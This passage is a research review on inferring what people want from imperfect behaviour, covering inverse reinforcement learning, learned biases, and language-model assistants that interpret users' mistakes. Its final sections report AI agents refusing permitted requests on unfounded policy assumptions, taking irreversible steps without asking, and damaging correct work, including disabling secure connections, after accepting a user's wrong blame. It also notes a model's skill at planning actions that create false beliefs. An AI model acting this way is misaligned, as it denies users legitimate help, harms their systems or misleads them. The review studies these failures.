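If the observer's model is correct, a person's irrationality can even help the observer infer what they want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan prove this with a choice between two actions. Suppose a person can take a cup of coffee, worth 1, 2 or 3 points to them, or take nothing, worth zero. A perfectly rational person always takes the coffee, so the observer never learns how much they like it. A Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 1 takes it 73, 88 or 95 per cent of the time, respectively, so after enough choices the observer can tell which value is right.

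This depends on knowing β, because someone with a β of 2 who values coffee at 1 point makes the same choices as someone with a β of 1 who values it at 2.

Systematic errors can be informative too. The researchers simulated a driver who wants to move into a lane of slower cars without losing speed. The observer knows how far ahead the driver plans and must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars regardless of the weight. One who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but leaves the road to overtake if it matters a lot.

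| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of inferred and true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

With four possible weights, 25 per cent is no better than guessing. The last column comes from a different inference method, where a value of 1 means the inferred rewards have the right proportions. That method did badly with the far-sighted driver even though the researchers started its search at the correct answer.

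The researchers also tested several biases in 20 small random environments. Given enough observations, every bias except one based on loss aversion was more informative than perfect rationality at one or more strengths. Other strengths of the same biases often made inference worse, so this doesn't mean that a typical biased person is easier to understand.

The benefit disappears if the observer's model is wrong. When the observer treated systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than the prior it held before watching them. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. The observer wrongly infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

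But the model doesn't have to be perfect. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but got its strength wrong still did much better than one who assumed the errors were random noise. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness was also better than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. These tests all used simulated people, partly because researchers have no independent record of real people's true rewards.

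### Learning the errors from demonstrations

A researcher who chooses by hand which bias to model can choose the wrong one. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes the student has a weakness for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to motivate having a program learn from data how people turn rewards into actions.

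Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem, they could not do this without assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then considered two settings:

- In one, the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.
- In the other, the observer never knows, but assumes that the person is close to optimal.

Their planner is a *value iteration network*, a neural network that repeatedly updates the value of each square in a grid from the values of its neighbours. It takes a map and a set of rewards, and predicts what the person will do. Training can adjust either the network or the rewards until the predictions match the person's behaviour. The program infers what someone wants by holding the network fixed and adjusting the rewards.

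When the rewards were known for the training grids, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 grids and then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the reward estimates together on 8,000 grids.

The people were again simulated. Six made no random errors: one was optimal, two were tempted by nearby rewards, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was too cautious. The other six were noisy versions of these. To score each method, the researchers planned with the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward the plans earned. The table shows the average for each group.

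| Method | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Neural planner, learns with some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural planner, learns without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the errors was better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural planner's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit, because an exact calculation recovered 98 per cent of the reward for the optimal agent, compared with 87 to 89 per cent for the learning methods. The table supports their conclusion for people who act without random noise, including biased ones, but for people who act with it, the exact planner did far worse than either learning method. The scoring may also have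 hidden some of the benefit of learning, because an observer who assumes optimality can identify the best square and score well as long as a biased person eventually reaches it.

Starting from an optimal agent was essential. When the researchers skipped that step and trained the network and rewards together from scratch, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 3 per cent of the maximum. Yet in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal agent. As Steinhardt and Evans had warned, a program can predict people's actions well and still be almost completely wrong about what they want.

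The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong. Someone who plans a journey carefully may plan a week's work badly, and a model of their planning learned from the journeys would then lead to wrong inferences about their goals at work.

### Errors that depend on the choice

Some recent theory supports the idea that certain errors are harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if an expert's behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. A wrong β is one such case, since it only rescales the rewards.

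The guarantee requires the same slightly wrong reward to explain the expert's behavior in every environment. This assumption fits someone who is a little mistaken about the objective. It doesn't fit someone who thinks a closed shortcut is open, because that person seems to want the café in one building and the library in another. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated a driver who overlooked ice.

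People's errors can also change over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning how people act suboptimally, including those of Reddy and colleagues and of Laidlaw and Dragan, treat a person's policy as fixed. Hong and colleagues simulated people at different stages of learning Lunar Lander and found that the error in the inferred reward still shrank as the model of the person improved. But each simulated person stayed at one stage while the observer watched.

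Bias can vary between people answering the same question. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists influences on people's stated preferences, including framing, group pressure and the order of the options. One response is to assume a lower value of the rationality parameter β for questions that tend to mislead people. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that this also discounts answers from people who avoided the bias, and adjusts β for individual responses instead.

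Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer the worse of two similar options because of the question's wording, and 30 choose the better one. When the options are close in value, each judgement counts roughly in proportion to its β. Reducing β to a tenth for everyone turns 70 against 30 into 7 against 3, so the worse option still wins. Reducing it only for the biased judgements gives 7 against 30. The observer then reaches the right answer, but must first identify which judgements were biased.

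## Language models and assistants that interpret mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs assumptions about what people want and what counts as a mistake. People often write down such assumptions, for example when they explain why a friend was late. Language models learn from this writing, so Armstrong tested whether a language model could supply the assumptions.

Armstrong gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the chess example from his disagreement with Russell. In his prompt, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and had moved a queen to d3 when d4 would have been better. Armstrong asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3's answer was that he definitely did, and it mentioned the money and the prestige. Armstrong then described the same move in a game against Kasparov's young daughter, whom Kasparov was trying to encourage. This time the answer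 was that it was hard to be sure, but that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning.

The second question mentions the encouragement, which almost gives away the answer. GPT-3 might also have given the same two answers about a good move, so the test shows more about how it uses context than about how it interprets mistakes. Armstrong thought that GPT-3 had some judgement and that later models would have more. He added that such a model handles only descriptions, so someone still has to make sure that a word like "flourishing" refers to the right thing in the world.

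One reader objected that people seldom describe their goals accurately and that behaviour is easier to put into words. The reader suggested asking a model how someone with a given goal would behave, then inferring the goal from the behaviour, which is roughly what some later systems do.

### How later models do on similar tests

Language models now do much better on written tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions, adapted partly from classic experiments, including Meltzoff's. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, got more than 80 per cent right, while the Llama 2 models of 2023 got 45 to 55 per cent. However, half the models scored about 20 per cent or less on questions about what another person perceives. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on a task about hidden emotions but only 62 per cent on one about whether a person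 who has seen something knows about it. This is a serious weakness in a model that interprets mistakes, because a wrong turn may be sensible given what the person could see.

A written test also has to describe the slip, and the wording may reveal what the person was trying to do. Films don't have this problem, and models do worse with them. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on animations of triangles whose movements suggest intentions. The models attributed less intention to the triangles than typical adults do.

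*True (VIS) Lies* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Armstrong's question. In it, models and visualisation experts judged why someone had made a misleading chart. The experts tended to attribute poor design to accident, but faulty reasoning, such as cherry-picking, to intent. No model's judgements of intent scored above 0.73 for similarity to the experts', and the models tended to converge on a different pattern. A language model may therefore judge consistently which errors are innocent, but not in the way humans do.

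### Models that propose and planners that check

A language model can suggest a plausible goal without checking whether that goal explains what the person did. A planner can check this by working out how someone with that goal would act, but it must be given the possible goals and the rules of the situation, which a language model can help supply.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, combine them in a system called LIRAS. It works in four steps:

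1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a description of the situation and writes the dynamics as a short program.
2. It lists the goals and beliefs the person might have, what actions might cost and what the person can see.
3. It turns each picture into a symbolic map, square by square.
4. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search calculates the posterior, using the Boltzmann formula for the person's actions.

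The researchers tested LIRAS on the lunch-truck animations and on new versions of the gem maze. The table gives correlations with people's judgements. OpenAI's o3 was a leading reasoning model at the time.

| Task | LIRAS | Gemini alone | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks: what the student believed | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Trucks: what the student wanted | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Gems: a key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
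| Gems: a key opens any number of doors | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Gems: a key opens a door of another colour | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.79 |

Much of the improvement on the truck task came from calculating the answers from the symbolic models. When Gemini was given the finished models but had to estimate the answers itself, it scored only 0.03 for beliefs and 0.19 for desires. Baker and colleagues' hand-built model scored 0.78 and 0.91 on the same task, so generating the model automatically reduced accuracy only for desires.

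The gem mazes resemble Armstrong's test, because the movements stay the same while a sentence of context changes. In one maze, a player walks past the nearer keys towards a key in the top right corner. When each key worked once, people inferred that the player wanted gem B. When keys were reusable, that key would also open the way to gem A, and people rated the two gems about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment, but OpenAI's o3 rated A and B about equally likely when each key worked once and favoured B when keys were reusable.

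LIRAS starts by treating all the goals on its list as equally likely, so it doesn't use what a language model may have learned about what people usually want. It also needs a grid and explicit rules, even for things people can work out for themselves, such as that a student can't walk through a building.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* uses a language model as the planner. The model supplies the probability of each action given a goal, a belief and the state of a household. For each possible explanation, the system multiplies the probabilities of the person's actions, then compares the results, much as the reader of Armstrong's test suggested.

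The largest model in the study, with 405 billion parameters, was costly to train further. The researchers trained a small model on simulated household activity instead, and used the change in its predictions to adjust the large one:

adjusted probability ∝ large model × (trained small model / untrained small model)

If training made the small model three times as likely to predict "open the cabinet", the system triples the large model's probability for that action, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one.

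The test had 600 questions about people looking for things in an apartment. The system answered 81.3 per cent correctly, compared with 76.7 per cent for the best earlier method and 93.0 per cent for people. Without the adjustment, the large model scored 69.4 per cent. The system still had difficulty with false beliefs. It scored 76 per cent on questions about whether someone held a false belief, compared with 97 per cent for people, and 80 per cent on questions about what a person with a false belief wanted, compared with 92 per cent for people.

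### Inferring a robot's task from a demonstration

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, a robot must infer a task from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes explanations, such as "put the utensils in the pot, in order of size", and writes each one as a short Python program. Each program turns any new scene into goals, ordered steps and constraints. A planner scores the programs, and the vision-language model uses the scores to revise them.

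The score depends partly on whether the demonstrator's strategy was sensible compared with the alternatives. For each strategy, the planner samples many ways to carry it out and calculates

F = −(1/β) log(average of exp(−β × cost))

where a sample that breaks the rules adds zero to the average. A low F is better. Suppose β is 1 and the planner tries 100 versions of two strategies. All the versions of the first work, at a cost of 3, so F is 3. Only one version of the second works, at a cost of 1, and F is 5.6. The first strategy is the more rational choice even though the second contains the cheapest single movement, because people tend to avoid plans that leave no room for error.

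A more specific explanation also scores higher if it fits the demonstration. Suppose someone carries a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright. If only one in 20 of the easy ways to move the mug would keep it upright, the demonstration is about 20 times as probable when the task includes keeping the mug upright as when the task is only to move it to the coaster.

The researchers tested the method on 35 simulated tasks and compared it with a language model that refined its own explanations without a planner. With three demonstrations of spatial tasks, the robot succeeded in 59 per cent of new scenes, compared with 22 per cent for the language model alone. When the task also involved conditions or counting, the figures were 24 and 14 per cent. On a real robot arm, the method found the right explanation for three of four long tasks. The resulting plans worked in 57 per cent of new scenes, compared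 with 10 per cent without the planner's scoring.

These demonstrations were imperfect but successful. The method first checks whether the demonstration achieved the proposed goal, and if it didn't, assigns that goal a probability of zero. It would therefore rule out the correct explanation of Meltzoff's dumbbell demonstration, that the adult was trying to pull the dumbbell apart, because the adult never succeeded. The method can handle a detour or a clumsy movement, but to handle a failed attempt it would need a likelihood that allows the result to differ from the goal.

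### Obeying, correcting, asking or warning

An assistant that has inferred a person's goal still has to decide what to do about the mistake. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program stops with an error about a missing package, and who asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment (a separate collection of installed software), so reinstalling won't help.

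The assistant could reinstall the package as asked, silently switch to the right environment, ask what the user wants, or reinstall the package and warn that the problem probably lies elsewhere. Let p be the probability that the user only wants the program to run. Otherwise, the user wants a fresh copy for some other reason, perhaps because a file is damaged. The table gives invented figures for how many minutes of the user's time each option would take.

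| Response | User wants the program to run | User wants a fresh copy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstall | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Switch silently | 0 | 30 | 30(1 − p) |
| Ask first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reinstall and warn | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 2.5p |

With these costs, the assistant should obey if p is below about 7 per cent, obey and warn if it is between 7 and 60 per cent, ask if it is between 60 and 93 per cent, and make the switch silently if it is above 93 per cent.

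A wrong correction takes longer to fix when the assistant makes it silently, because the user first has to discover that something changed. If the assistant mentions the change, the user might spend 5 minutes undoing a wrong correction or half a minute reading about a right one. If the correction has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the average time lost is just under 1 minute, compared with 2 minutes for asking and 3 for switching silently. The assistant Reddy and colleagues built for Lunar Lander corrected silently, but its users saw the effect at once and could press another key.

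The case for asking before obeying is strongest when a request is irreversible. Suppose the user asks the assistant to delete the environment, and doing so by mistake would lose 500 minutes of work. A warning afterwards would not recover the work, so asking first is better than obeying if there is more than a 0.4 per cent chance that the user is mistaken.

The request itself is weak evidence about p, because both kinds of user would make it. The assistant can learn more by checking whether the package is installed and rereading the conversation. Asking a good question also helps. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), small language models had to guess a person's goal without a list of possibilities. They ranked the right goal first 56 per cent of the time and in their top three 87 per cent of the time, so a question that offered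 those three would usually include the right answer.

### Assistants given faulty instructions

Requests like the one about the package are common. Ruan and colleagues examined real conversations between programmers and coding assistants and judged about 47 per cent of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. The assistants recognised the problem and adapted in 19.1 per cent of those cases. They mostly followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. Asking may have been the right response in some cases, so the 19.1 per cent figure may somewhat overstate the failure.

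The researchers then built 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a false belief. In one, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One model accepted the cook's premise and suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch. GPT-5 explained that the paste shouldn't go into the pot like that and suggested another way to prepare it.

A language model scored the proposed solutions out of 100. The table shows each model's average score across four subject areas when the researchers only asked for help, when they told the model to infer the user's beliefs and background before helping, and when they also gave it ten turns of earlier conversation.

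| Model | Asked to help | Infers beliefs first | With ten earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to reason step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs, raised its score only to 26. The models could evidently use the idea of a false belief but often did not do so unprompted. Earlier conversation helped even more. Giving models the beliefs and backgrounds of other users lowered the average score, so a wrong inference about the user can be worse than none.

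Every user in these scenarios is mistaken, so an assistant that suspected everyone of a false belief could score well but exasperate users in practice.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found a similar gap between inferring an intention and acting on it. All six models in the study internally represented what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish, but three still responded to the message's literal content by default. The prompt can also affect how well an assistant acts on unclear instructions. In *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), GPT-4o chose slightly better actions than human participants when its prompt contained worked examples. With a simpler prompt, its actions were often possible but inefficient.

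### Noticing the mistake in time

An assistant that watches someone must also decide when to help. In *MindHelper*'s simulated homes (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a robot sees David's apple end up in the refrigerator while David still believes it is elsewhere. The robot should wait until this false belief gets in his way, then bring him the apple. In other episodes, repeated failure at the same action is the sign that someone needs help.

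GPT-5.4 did not intervene in 99.5 per cent of the episodes where nobody needed help, but it intervened at the right time in only 10.6 per cent of those where somebody did. Gemini 3.1 Pro never intervened at the right time. A high score on the first measure is not evidence of understanding by itself, because a robot that did nothing would score 100 per cent.

The researchers' system, MindClaw, records where things are and, separately, where each person believes those things are. It intervened on time in about 36 per cent of the episodes that called for help, and completed 14 per cent of tasks, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-5.4. Without the record of beliefs, it completed none. Toddlers who fetch a dropped marker have an easier problem, because the adult's reaching shows them both what is wrong and when to help.

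A warning also has to convince the person. In one test in *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), a simulated cook makes a mistake without mentioning it, and the assistant has to notice it by watching. A trusting cook accepts the first correct warning, while a distrustful one also wants to see the evidence. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 did better than people at planning actions that would lead others to hold a particular belief. An assistant could use this skill to correct a false belief or to create one.

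### When the assistant gets the person wrong

Assistants also override sound requests. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes users who say what they want piece by piece, or in words that don't match the company's policy. The agent assumes without evidence that the combination is not allowed and refuses a request it could have met. In another failure, a user confirms one of several items and the agent takes an irreversible step without asking about the rest.

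Agents can also defeat a person's goal by accepting the person's account too readily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on tasks in which someone wrongly blames correct work for a later problem. For example, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for an error and asks the agent to fix it. The agent finds no replacement certificate, recognises that removing the setting would disable secure connections, and removes it anyway.

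The manager wants a working site and is mistaken only about the cause of the error. Nobody asked the agent to remove the setting, so by choosing to remove it, the agent acts on the manager's false belief at the expense of the goal. The agent cannot check the manager's claim because the evidence is on another system. The researchers therefore count it as correct to leave the work unchanged and ask for that evidence.

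The worst-performing model damaged correct work in 60 per cent of runs. Weaker models tended to accept blame and then make the damaging change, whereas stronger ones often made it after finding evidence that the work was right. Agents were more likely to damage work they had just finished than earlier work that came with saved evidence. An instruction about evidence reduced false confessions, and a separate check that could intervene while the agent was working reduced the damage by 74 per cent.
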